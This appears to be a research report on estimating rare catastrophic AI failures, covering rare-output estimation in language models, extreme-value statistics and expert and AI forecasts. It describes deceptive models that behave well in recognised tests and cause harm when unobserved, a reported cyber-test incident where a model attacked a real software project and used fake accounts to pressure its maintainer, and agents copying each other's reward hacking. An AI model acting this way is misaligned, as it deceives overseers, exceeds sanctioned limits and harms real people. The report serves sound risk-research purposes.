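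Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two methods for estimating the probability of a rare event in three tiny language models. The event was a model having one particular token as its top choice for the next token, given random input such as a string of Spanish words. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method then had only about 65,000 runs to estimate them.

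The first approach was importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues applied by altering the model. Wu and Hilton instead altered the inputs, favouring those likely to produce the token. The second approach, extrapolation, records the network's activity just before the output, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines parts from different runs as if they were independent. This turns 65,000 runs into more than four billion combinations, some of which may produce the token even if none of the original runs did.

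Importance sampling was more accurate than the other method, and both beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. The probability of that output is still easy to calculate. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures could be dangerous even in a test.

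Parulekar and Liu (2026) revised the comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Using the same three models, they found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest events, while extrapolation gave estimates that were too high. Their own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as a one-in-a-billion event could be nine steps with a one-in-ten chance each. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered. The best method depended on how heavily the scoring penalised each kind of error. Extrapolation could do better when underestimates were penalised heavily, because it tended to overestimate.

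*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) keeps the original model and its inputs unchanged. As the model generates answers, the method shifts sampling effort towards the partial answers that look most informative about the rare event.

The Alignment Research Center has since found a case where its approach does beat sampling. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities of rare outputs without running any inputs through the network. Their method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples, and its relative error was under 30% even for events with a probability near one in 570,000, which that many samples would almost always miss. But these networks had random weights. Training adds structure that the method doesn't yet handle, and a dangerous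 behaviour would come from that structure.

### Failure by choice

The center worries most about deceptive systems, which behave well in training so that they can cause harm later. A catastrophic act usually takes a complicated plan, which a harmless system is very unlikely to carry out by accident but a deceptive system would carry out on purpose when it had a good opportunity.

Deception undermines a forecast based on near misses. Suppose a deceptive model causes harm only when it sees a cue suggesting that nobody can stop it. In 1,000 test inputs without the cue, the highest probability of harm might be one in a trillion, and the scores used for the forecast might lie on a perfectly straight line. If one real input in 10,000 carries the cue and the model then causes harm 90% of the time, a million uses would produce roughly 90 failures. The error resembles the one caused by leaving a kind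 of input out of the test, but a bigger test may not fix it. A large enough random sample will eventually include a rare jailbreak, whereas a deceptive model can hold back in every test it recognises.

The center thinks that estimating the probability of catastrophe might catch such a model. However good the model is at spotting tests, it will probably fail to recognize one occasionally. If it acts harmfully in one test in a billion, a search for bad inputs will almost certainly miss it, but its probability of catastrophe is still far above a harmless model's, so even an imprecise estimate could reveal the difference. Wu and Hilton suggest making such estimates over a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every possible real input at least a tiny probability.

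This approach depends on a reliable automatic detector of catastrophic actions, which the center says it doesn't yet know how to build. A model that could always tell tests from real use would also escape detection. If p instead rises gradually as tests become more realistic, developers could measure and extrapolate the rise.

### Models that recognise tests

A model can behave differently in a test without being deceptive. For example, a model might misbehave once in 1,000 tasks when it takes the task to be real, and once in a million when it takes it to be a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate is about one in 10,000, which is ten times too low. If it recognises 99.9%, the measured rate is about one in 500,000, which is 500 times too low. Running more tests of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

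Mistakes also happen in the other direction. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took its attack outside the simulated network. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI reports no real-world harm. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

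Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the scenario in simulation. The model often concluded in its reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it had said an attack would harm real people. A developer therefore can't dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model treated the situation as unreal, since it may do the same in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence.

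Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. Newer models behaved better in the scenario, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this reflects better training or recognition of the test. The two explanations lead to opposite forecasts, because an improvement from better training should carry over to real use, but one that depends on recognising the test would disappear when there are no signs of a test.

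### A thousand copies

Knowing one system's failure rate isn't enough to predict how bad the worst day will be, because many systems may fail together. If 1,000 unrelated systems each fail on one day in 1,000, they average one failure a day. So do 1,000 copies of a single system that all fail on the same one day in 1,000, but on that day there are 1,000 failures.

| Failures in one day | Unrelated systems | Copies that fail together |
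|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 99.9% |
| At least 1 | 63% | 0.1% |
| At least 10 | 1 in 9 million | 0.1% |
| All 1,000 | 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰ | 0.1% |

If a thousand AI systems each fail on one day in a thousand, an average of one fails per day. Ten or more would fail on the same day only about once in 25,000 years if their failures were independent, but if the systems are copies that fail together, all thousand fail at once about every three years. If the systems run hospital pharmacies, staff can cover for one failure a day indefinitely, but perhaps not for a thousand at once.

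Jones and colleagues forecast aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure, which doesn't capture this. That chance is 63% a day for the unrelated systems and only 0.1% for the copies, so the copies look safer by that measure.

Shared failures also make a clean record less informative. If 1,000 systems run for 100 days without a failure, they seem to provide 100,000 trials, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.003% on the daily failure rate. If the systems can only fail together, there have been just 100 trials and the limit is 3%. Systems that all fail together on one day in 1,000 have a 90% chance of getting through 100 days without a failure.

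Real deployments lie between these extremes. Copies of a language model receive different inputs and generate text partly at random, so most of their failures happen separately. But they can all fail at once because of a faulty update, a jailbreak that spreads online, or a cue that triggers misbehavior in a deceptive model. Even if only 1% of each system's failures come from a cause that affects all 1,000, they all fail together about once in 270 years instead of practically never.

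### Cheating that spreads

Agents that work together can also pass failures to one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents could pass an automated check by cheating on a task, and they could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of agents that saw only legitimate work, a figure reported in Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026).

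A forecast based on single agents might be far too low if agents copy each other's cheating. Suppose the first of five agents cheats 4% of the time, and each of the other four copies the cheat 94% of the time after seeing it accepted. All five then cheat in about 3% of teams. If each cheated independently 4% of the time, all five would cheat in about one team in ten million.

Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record.

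In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. That gap alone doesn't show who copied whom, but Vaid's other experiments tested the effect of exposure directly by changing what agents saw. Newsroom America reports that cheating in these networks rose from 11% to 30% over successive rounds, and that warnings from agents that followed the rules limited the spread.

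Models differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty check in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat, according to Newsroom America. The tasks were controlled programming exercises, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are better evidence of how easily cheating spreads once it starts than of how often it would start in ordinary use.

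## How can the size of rare losses be estimated from few or no cases?

If a few dozen large losses are on record, an analyst can fit a curve to them and extend it to larger ones, though the estimate may be off by a factor of hundreds. AI is much closer to having no large losses on record, and without any, the estimate depends mostly on assumptions or on data from other kinds of events, such as wars, pandemics and cyberattacks.

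Forecasts of misbehaviour aren't enough to estimate the size of losses, because a chatbot that leaks a password might cause no loss or might shut down a hospital.

### Fitting a curve to the largest losses

The standard method, called peaks over threshold, is the one the analyst used for the invented electricity market, where 20 of 400 incidents in four years exceeded the statistical threshold of $5 million. The analyst looks for the ξ and β that make those 20 losses most probable under the generalised Pareto distribution. The other 380 matter only for the share of losses above the threshold, so the tail is

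P(Y > y) = (n_u/n) × (1 + ξ(y − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

where n is the number of incidents and n_u is the number above the threshold u. Here n_u/n is 5%.

Suppose the fit gives a ξ of 0.8 and a β of $5 million. To check the threshold, the analyst repeats the fit with a higher one. If the distribution is right, ξ should stay the same and β should grow by ξ times the increase in the threshold. Raising the threshold from $5 million to $10 million should raise β to $9 million. If ξ keeps changing as the threshold rises, the first threshold was too low or the distribution is wrong. The check is weak, though, because only about ten losses would remain above $10 million.

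Twenty losses are too few to estimate ξ precisely. In large samples the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n_u, which here is 1.8/√20, or about 0.4. The 95% interval runs from about 0.01, which gives an almost exponential tail, to 1.59, which gives an infinite average loss. The table shows how often the market would lose more than $1 billion in one incident at different values of ξ, assuming five losses a year above the threshold.

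| ξ | Chance that a loss above $5 million exceeds $1 billion | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 4 × 10⁴⁷ | 7 × 10⁴⁶ years |
| 0.4 | 1 in 58,000 | 12,000 years |
| 0.8 | 1 in 570 | 114 years |
| 1.2 | 1 in 96 | 19 years |
| 1.59 | 1 in 37 | 7 years |

(The table keeps β at $5 million. A real fit would lower β as ξ rises, which would narrow the range somewhat.)

Cutting the standard error to 0.1 would take about 324 losses above the threshold, or 65 years of data. The AI models trading in that market would change many times in that time. Perrier recommends the peaks-over-threshold method for AI losses but doesn't apply it to any.

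### The rate of something that hasn't happened

The fit uses $10 million losses as evidence about $1 billion losses. This fails for a catastrophe with a different cause, such as the market passing its critical point. The only direct evidence about the rate of such a catastrophe is how long we have gone without one.

If catastrophes arrive at a steady rate, the rule of three applies to years as it does to trials. Four years without a catastrophe rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 0.75 a year, or one catastrophe every 16 months. Lowering that limit to one per century would take 300 years without a catastrophe.

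The rate is also unlikely to be steady. If it has doubled every year because use has doubled, the same four years are consistent with a rate of 1.6 in the fourth year and 3.2 in the fifth. An analyst could count uses instead of years, but only if the risk per use has stayed the same.

Research on epidemics shows why it helps to estimate rate and size separately. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, studied 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. One distribution described the epidemics' intensity (yearly deaths as a share of the world's population) over the whole period, but the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold. They therefore kept the intensity distribution fixed and let the rate change. By their estimate, an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza could be expected once every 91 years at the time, and once every 400 years now.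 A model with a constant rate gives 235 years for both dates.

### What a prior adds

A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior, a distribution describing what the analyst believes before seeing the record. The gamma distribution is a convenient prior for event rates, and it works like an imaginary record of *a* events in *b* years. After *k* observed events in *t* years, the mean of the updated distribution is (a + k)/(b + t). The table applies four priors to the same four years without a catastrophe.

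| Prior | Estimated yearly rate | Chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All rates equally likely (1 event in 0 years) | 0.25 | 71% |
| Jeffreys prior, a common default (half an event in 0 years) | 0.125 | 47% |
| 1 event in 100 years | 0.0096 | 8.8% |
| 1 event in 10,000 years | 0.0001 | 0.1% |

The answers differ by a factor of 700 entirely because the priors differ. In the third row, the four years of data lowered the ten-year figure only from 9.1% to 8.8%. Even the two priors meant to express ignorance give different answers, and both answers are alarmingly high simply because four years is a short time.

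A single catastrophe can be far more informative than several years without one. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that catastrophes happen on average once every ten years or once every thousand. After four years without a catastrophe, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 40%. If a catastrophe then happens in the fifth year, the probability rises to more than 98%, but too late to help prevent that catastrophe.

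### Tails from pandemics, wars and cyberattacks

Analysts can take a prior from experts or from another field that has more data. For pandemics, *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) collected 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people, and fitted a distribution to the 25 that killed more than about 200,000. For wars, *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) used 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths each. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) fitted a distribution to the 51 deadliest wars between states from 1823 to 2003.

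Cyber risk is the closest of these fields to AI. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) analyses complaints to the French Gendarmerie. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) uses insurance claims to find more than 150 events that each hit at least two organisations.

| Loss measured | Source | ξ |
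|---|---|---|
| Deaths per epidemic | Cirillo and Taleb | 1.62 |
| Epidemic intensity | Marani and colleagues | 1.40 |
| Deaths per armed conflict | Cirillo and Taleb | 1.50 |
| Battle deaths per interstate war | Clauset | 1.9 |
| Victims per cyber event | Henderson and colleagues | 1.35 |
| Damage per cyber complaint | Dacorogna and colleagues | 0.8 |

These papers report different measures of the tail. Clauset and Henderson et al. give the exponent of the probability density, which is one more than the exponent of the exceedance curve. Cirillo and Taleb give the reciprocal of the exceedance exponent. On their measure, Clauset's 1.53 becomes 1/0.53, or about 1.9, compared with their own estimate of 1.50.

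Cyber researchers disagree about whether the average loss is finite. Dacorogna and colleagues found that it is, but Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, found that losses in a commercial database mostly followed distributions with an infinite average. Only 3,792 of the 132,126 events in that database had both a monetary loss and the company details needed for the analysis. The events with published losses are probably not a random sample, so part of the disagreement may come from incomplete records.

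The estimate depends heavily on which field ξ is borrowed from. Suppose the electricity analyst combines the market's own ξ (0.8, standard error 0.4) with a borrowed value whose standard error is 0.2. If the borrowed value is 0.8, from the French complaints, the combined ξ stays at 0.8 and a $1 billion loss comes once in 114 years, whereas a value of 1.5, from armed conflicts, raises ξ to 1.36 and the same loss comes once in 12 years.

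### When nobody is left to kill

A ξ above 1 implies an infinite average, but no war or epidemic can kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb deal with this by stretching the scale. If L is the smallest loss under study and H is the world's population, they replace each death toll y with

z = L − H log((H − y)/(H − L))

For most events this changes almost nothing. With H at 7.7 billion, a toll of 10 million stays at about 10 million. A toll of half the world's population becomes 5.3 billion, 99% of it becomes 35 billion, and all of it becomes infinity. They fit the generalised Pareto distribution to the stretched values, which have no upper limit, and then convert back to get a finite average they call the shadow mean.

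For epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people, the shadow mean is 20.1 million deaths, while the average recorded toll is 13.9 million. For wars, with tolls adjusted to today's population, the shadow mean is about twice the recorded average. The recorded averages are lower because history is too short to include the worst events that the curve allows.

The choice of ceiling has a modest effect on the shadow mean. When Cirillo and Taleb raised the ceiling from 7.2 to 9 billion in the war study, the shadow mean rose by about 9%. With a ξ of 1.5, it grows roughly with the cube root of the ceiling. Analysts could easily disagree tenfold about the ceiling for AI losses in money, and a tenfold increase would about double the shadow mean.

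A more basic objection is that the losses may not follow a power law. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, found that a log-normal distribution, whose average is finite, fitted the same 72 epidemics as well as the power law did. The power law's ξ also kept falling as the threshold rose, which is what the threshold check would show if the true curve were log-normal. Simulated log-normal data produced the same pattern.

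The dispute matters less for some questions than for others. With the published parameters, the chance that an epidemic on this list kills more than a billion people is about 1 in 260 under Cirillo and Taleb's curve and 1 in 400 under Corral's. Corral's curve has the higher average, about 25 million deaths per epidemic against 7 million, so a finite average doesn't imply lower risk. Its average is higher because the curve has no ceiling and puts some probability on tolls larger than the world's population.

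Cirillo and Taleb also tested whether inaccurate historical records could explain their result. They changed every death toll at random by up to 20%, ten thousand times, and ξ always stayed above 1, with a standard deviation of 0.10. But because there are so few large epidemics, the standard error of ξ is 0.52. A 95% interval for ξ runs from about 0.6 to 2.6, and they accept that more data could make the estimated average finite.

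### How far a fit can stretch

Henderson and colleagues extended their curve to cyber events far larger than any in their claims data. They estimated that an event the size of the 2023 breach of MOVEit, a file-transfer program, would occur about every 4 years, one ten times larger every 28 years, and one a hundred times larger every 206 years. They put the loss from the largest at about $200 billion and concluded that insurers could bear it.

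The 206-year estimate is doubtful for several reasons. It is an average over 10,000 refits to resampled data, with a standard deviation of 621 years. Averaging waiting times also makes an event look rarer than it is. If half the refits gave 20 years and half gave 400, the average wait would be 210 years, but the average yearly chance would be 2.6%, or once in 38 years. Size is measured by the number of victims, adjusted for how many claims each year's data contained, and is only loosely related to financial loss. For example, the 2024 CDK Global attack cost about $1 billion but ranked only seventh.

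Past losses provide one check on the curve. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, there have been nine events at least ten times as costly since 1998, whereas the curve predicts about one. Henderson and colleagues reply that 82% of the losses in that record occurred between 1998 and 2004. The curve may well be accurate for recent years, then, but the process has changed, and the extrapolation to 206 years assumes that it won't change again.

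Some extrapolations go far beyond the recorded events. In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimated that pandemics killing most of humanity would occur less than 12,000 years apart on average, if a vaccine takes a year. The 1918 influenza, the most intense epidemic in their record, killed about 0.6% of the world's population per year. A pandemic that killed half the population in a year would be nearly 90 times as intense, and no data show that the same curve holds at that intensity.

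### Lookalike distributions

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, turns borrowing into a procedure. An analyst starts with the loss distribution of a similar process without AI, such as a warehouse robot that follows fixed rules. The analyst then adds a small probability ε (epsilon) of an extreme failure with loss Z, drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution:

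P(AI loss > y) = (1 − ε) × P(old loss > y) + ε × P(Z > y)

Alternatively, the analyst can use the old distribution unchanged and refit it as data from the AI system arrive.

Perrier illustrates this with a made-up business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. Replacing all three stages with AI cut the chance of a total cost above 30 units from 17% to 5%, but raised the average cost in the worst 5% of outcomes from 50 to 63. In a second version, where each stage moves between working, minor failure and major failure, AI made even the average outcome worse.

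These results can't show whether AI makes tails heavier, because Perrier assumed the heavier tail. For large enough y, the old process contributes almost nothing to the formula, so the tail comes almost entirely from ε and Z, which Perrier leaves to expert judgement. With a 2% chance of failure and a power law that starts at 10 units, the probability of a loss above 1,000 units is 1 in 500,000 if ξ is 0.5 and 1 in 5,000 if ξ is 1.

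One setting in the example also does the opposite of what Perrier intends. The "extreme" forecasting error averages 3.7 units, but ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10, so the "extreme" error is usually smaller than an ordinary one.

Refitting with new data avoids some of this guesswork, but the estimate of the tail improves slowly. If the AI system has one disastrous day in 10,000, the business would wait 27 years on average to see one, and until then the refitted curve would look reassuring. The method is most useful for comparing assumptions, such as finding how large ε would have to be before the AI version became the worse choice.

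### Is AI like a war or an epidemic?

Borrowing data from another field is most justified when losses there grow in the same way. According to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025), a conflict can become large only by starting large, lasting long or escalating. An AI failure could start large if a faulty update hits every copy of a model at once, last long if an error goes unnoticed for months, or escalate if agents copy one another's cheating.

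Harm from AI may stop growing for quite different reasons than an epidemic does. Marani and colleagues left out epidemics that vaccines or treatments ended, so their ξ of 1.40 describes epidemics that ended without modern medicine. A company can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers within hours, which should thin the tail, although it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Henderson and colleagues make a similar point about cyberattacks. As news of the NotPetya attack spread in 2017, companies that it hadn't reached switched off their computers.

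Borrowing from another field also assumes that its past resembles AI's future. Clauset found that a model with an unchanging rate and size distribution fits the wars of 1823 to 2003, including the relative peace after 1945. That peace would have to last about another hundred years to be clear evidence of a change. If 180 years of data on wars are too few to show whether the underlying process changed, a few years of data on AI incidents are too few to show a change in the tail, even though there are better reasons to expect one.

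### What the incident databases count

An alternative is to use records of AI failures. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) combines three databases into a set of 1,901 incidents. Editors select the entries in the AI Incident Database and in AIAAIC, a similar collection, while the OECD's monitor groups news reports automatically. The three overlap, so the study merged duplicates. Each also defines an incident differently, as *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out, and all three can include only incidents that become public.

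If half of all losses go unreported regardless of size, the estimated rate will be half the true rate, but the estimate of ξ won't be biased. Missing cases do bias ξ when larger losses are more likely to be reported. For example, if the true ξ is 0.5 and the chance of a report rises in proportion to the loss, the recorded losses will have a ξ of 1. The average loss will then appear to be infinite, although the true average is finite.

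Estimates also depend on how losses are grouped into events. If one faulty model costs a thousand companies $1 million each, the losses could be recorded as a thousand small incidents or a single $1 billion catastrophe. Historians have the same problem. Cirillo and Taleb warn that labels such as "the Mongol invasions" can merge many separate wars into one enormous event. Responsibility is also hard to assign. *Whose Risks Count?* counts an organisation as involved if it supplied or used the system that caused the harm, so one incident may implicate several. When a criminal uses a chatbot to improve an old fraud, it is unclear how much of the loss, if any, should be attributed to AI.

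The biggest obstacle is that the databases mostly don't record losses in a usable unit. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates 1,498 incidents on ten kinds of harm, but *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats the ratings as ordinal, meaning that they rank harms without measuring how far apart they are. A ranking alone doesn't determine ξ. Suppose each step up the scale is ten times rarer than the last. Then ξ is about 0.5 if each step means three times as much harm, and 2 if it means a hundred times as much.

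There seems to be no published tail for AI incidents measured in deaths or money. Some recent work comes close but measures something else:

- *RiskNet* (2026) groups news reports into 54,386 incidents and finds a power law in the number of reports per incident. This measures publicity, and a harmless but embarrassing failure can get plenty of it.
- *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) grades the severity of errors by 21 language models. For 17 of them the severities fall more slowly than an exponential curve, but none follows a pure power law. The grades have a maximum, so they can't show how the tail behaves beyond it.
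- *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) weights self-driving incidents by severity. It rates 96% of them negligible or minor and only three "substantial", far too few for a fit.

The last of these suggests that mandatory reports of serious incidents under the EU's AI Act could supply better severity data. For estimating the tail, a complete list of losses above a fixed amount would be more useful than a longer list of incidents of every size. The list would need the amount of each loss, a consistent rule for grouping losses, and a record of how much people were using the systems at the time.

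## What do experts and AI forecasters say about the tail?

In mid-2026 the median expert on a large panel gave a 0.3% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, and a 2% chance by 2050. Other published forecasts of AI catastrophe go above 20%. Differences in definition explain much of the gap, but some AI researchers think extinction is fairly likely within a decade. Scoring these forecasts can't soon show which are right, because forecasts of 0.1% and 1% get almost the same score until a catastrophe happens.

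### The main forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Its expert panel began with 339 members from industry, academia and elsewhere (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results. In the survey's main question, a catastrophe means that AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population, or over 800 million people, within five years. A second question used a much lower threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

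In September 2026 the institute began publishing forecasts by AI models, which it describes in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Each week four leading models search the web and submit probabilities with a short rationale. The headline figure is the median of the four. The first forecasts for a catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). One model, Claude Opus 5, gave a lower probability than the human experts.

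The highest figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study by a team at MIT and the University of Queensland. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk, each covering only the risks they knew about. For each risk they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards over the next five years.

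In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models for the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The question came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers and specified no date.

| Who, and when | What counts as a catastrophe | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, median, mid-2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |
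| Four AI models, median, September 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 0.01% within a year, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050, 12.3% by 2100 |
| Expert panel, median, mid-2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 62% by 2050 |
| Superforecasters, median, mid-2026 | Same | 70% by 2050 |
| General public, mid-2026 | Same | 35% by 2050 |
| Delphi experts, mean, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion, or comparable intangible harm | Over 10% by 2030 for 18 of 24 risks; highest 21.5% |
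| 1,321 AI researchers, median, 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power | 5%, no date |
| 241 language models, median, November 2026 | Same | 10%, no date |

The first two rows concern nearly the same event but spread the risk differently over time. The experts' figures imply a yearly risk that stays between about 0.06% and 0.09% for the rest of the century. The AI models' figures imply 0.01% in the first year, about 0.14% a year for the rest of this decade, 0.29% a year from 2031 to 2050, and 0.14% a year after that. This pattern is roughly what we would see from a forecaster who expected AI to pass some dangerous point after the first year and people to get better at managing it later.

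Agreement among AI models is weak evidence that their answers are right. In Kauk's study, the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of human researchers. But 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers largely repeat what people have already published. The same could be true of the institute's four models, which can find the expert panel's forecasts online.

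### How much of the gap is definition?

The Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from AI with dangerous capabilities, about 70 times the expert panel's 0.3%. But their threshold for catastrophe was a million deaths, about 800 times lower than the panel's, and a heavy enough tail can account for the difference between the two estimates. If deaths from AI followed a power law with a ξ of 1.62, the value Cirillo and Taleb found for epidemics, an event with at least 800 million deaths would be about 60 times rarer than one with at least a million. That would reduce the 21.5% to 0.4%, close to the panel's figure. A ξ of 0.8 would reduce it to 0.006%.

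That match is partly luck, because the two studies measure different things. A harm can reach the Delphi study's top level without killing anyone, since the rubric published by MIT FutureTech lists a "total surveillance state" and "global democratic collapse" alongside a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these may not be equally bad. They also raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot, because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. This suggests that steady losses could reach the threshold without any one disaster causing them. For example, the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of cybercrime losses in 2025, and five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion, though it is unclear how much of that to attribute to AI.

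The Delphi figures are means and the panel's are medians, and a few very high answers raise a mean much more than a median. The 1,321 AI researchers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so the choice of average can change the reported figure by a factor of three.

The two groups of experts may also differ in outlook. Some of the Delphi experts nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues think such volunteers may worry more about AI than other experts do. They add that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

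The Delphi percentages can't be added to get a total risk, either. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But the categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If the risks overlapped completely, the total would equal the largest one, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for a joint probability, and they warn readers not to infer one.

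### Do the forecasts fit one exceedance curve?

Forecasts at several severities are points on an exceedance curve. The curve can't rise with severity, because every event that kills a billion people also kills a million. It can be flat only if the smaller disaster never happens without the larger one. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives the example of a forecaster who puts both a pandemic and extinction by pandemic at 5% by 2100. That forecaster must believe any pandemic would kill everyone.

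The two studies fail this test when combined. The expert panel gave a 62% chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying these gives about 16% by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance of a harm with a far higher death threshold by 2030, from one of the 24 risks alone. If harm means the same thing in both studies, no one could consistently hold both views. An analyst therefore shouldn't draw a curve through forecasts from both studies.

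The panel's own forecasts pass the test, since 62% for the smaller event is above 2% for the larger. But the curve they imply is strange. To fit a power law, we first convert the two probabilities to expected numbers of events by 2050, which are 0.97 and 0.020, a ratio of 48. The severity thresholds of 50 and 800 million deaths differ by a factor of 16 million. A power law through both points needs

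ξ = log(16,000,000) / log(48) ≈ 4.3

With a ξ of 4.3, a disaster ten times larger is only 1.7 times rarer. The estimates of ξ for wars and epidemics in the previous section were all below 2.

Financial damage could explain some of this, because an event can meet the lower threshold through damage alone. In the institute's AI forecasts of smaller incidents, $220 billion in damage counts as 100,000 deaths, so $100 billion counts as about 45,000. Even if every event in the 62% were that large, ξ would be 2.5. With the epidemics' ξ of 1.62 instead, the chance of losing a tenth of humanity by 2050 would be about 0.2%, a tenth of the experts' estimate.

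The most likely explanation is that the experts don't place the two events on a single curve. For the smaller event, they most often pictured cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. A catastrophe that kills 800 million people would probably have a different cause, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI. If so, such catastrophes would form a separate hump in the distribution, like the runaway avalanches in a sandpile, and a tail fitted to smaller incidents would miss them.

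### Forecasts that depend on capability

Some surveys ask how the risk would change if AI reached a given level of ability. These forecasts come closest to the threshold picture, because they separate the chance of crossing a line from the danger beyond it. If q is the chance of crossing, then

P(catastrophe) = q × P(catastrophe if crossed) + (1 − q) × P(catastrophe if not crossed)

The expert panel considered two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

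| AI kills over 10% of humanity | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Overall | Implied q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 24% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 25% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 38% |

The last column, q, is the chance of rapid progress that would make the other three columns consistent if progress could only be slow or rapid. Since q always refers to progress by 2030, it should be the same in every row. The first two rows agree well but the third differs, though medians needn't obey this formula even when each person's forecasts do. On these figures, rapid progress accounts for about 80% of the risk by 2030 and over 60% by 2050.

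The AI forecasters answered a narrower question about how capable the best model will be in six months. If progress is faster than expected, at each forecaster's own 75th percentile, the chance of catastrophe by 2030 rises by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. If that is typical of the faster half of outcomes, the slower half must average about 0.27% for the overall chance to be 0.47%. Risk seems to rise gradually with faster progress rather than jump, though six months is a short time for progress to diverge.

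### A biosecurity test that AI passed early

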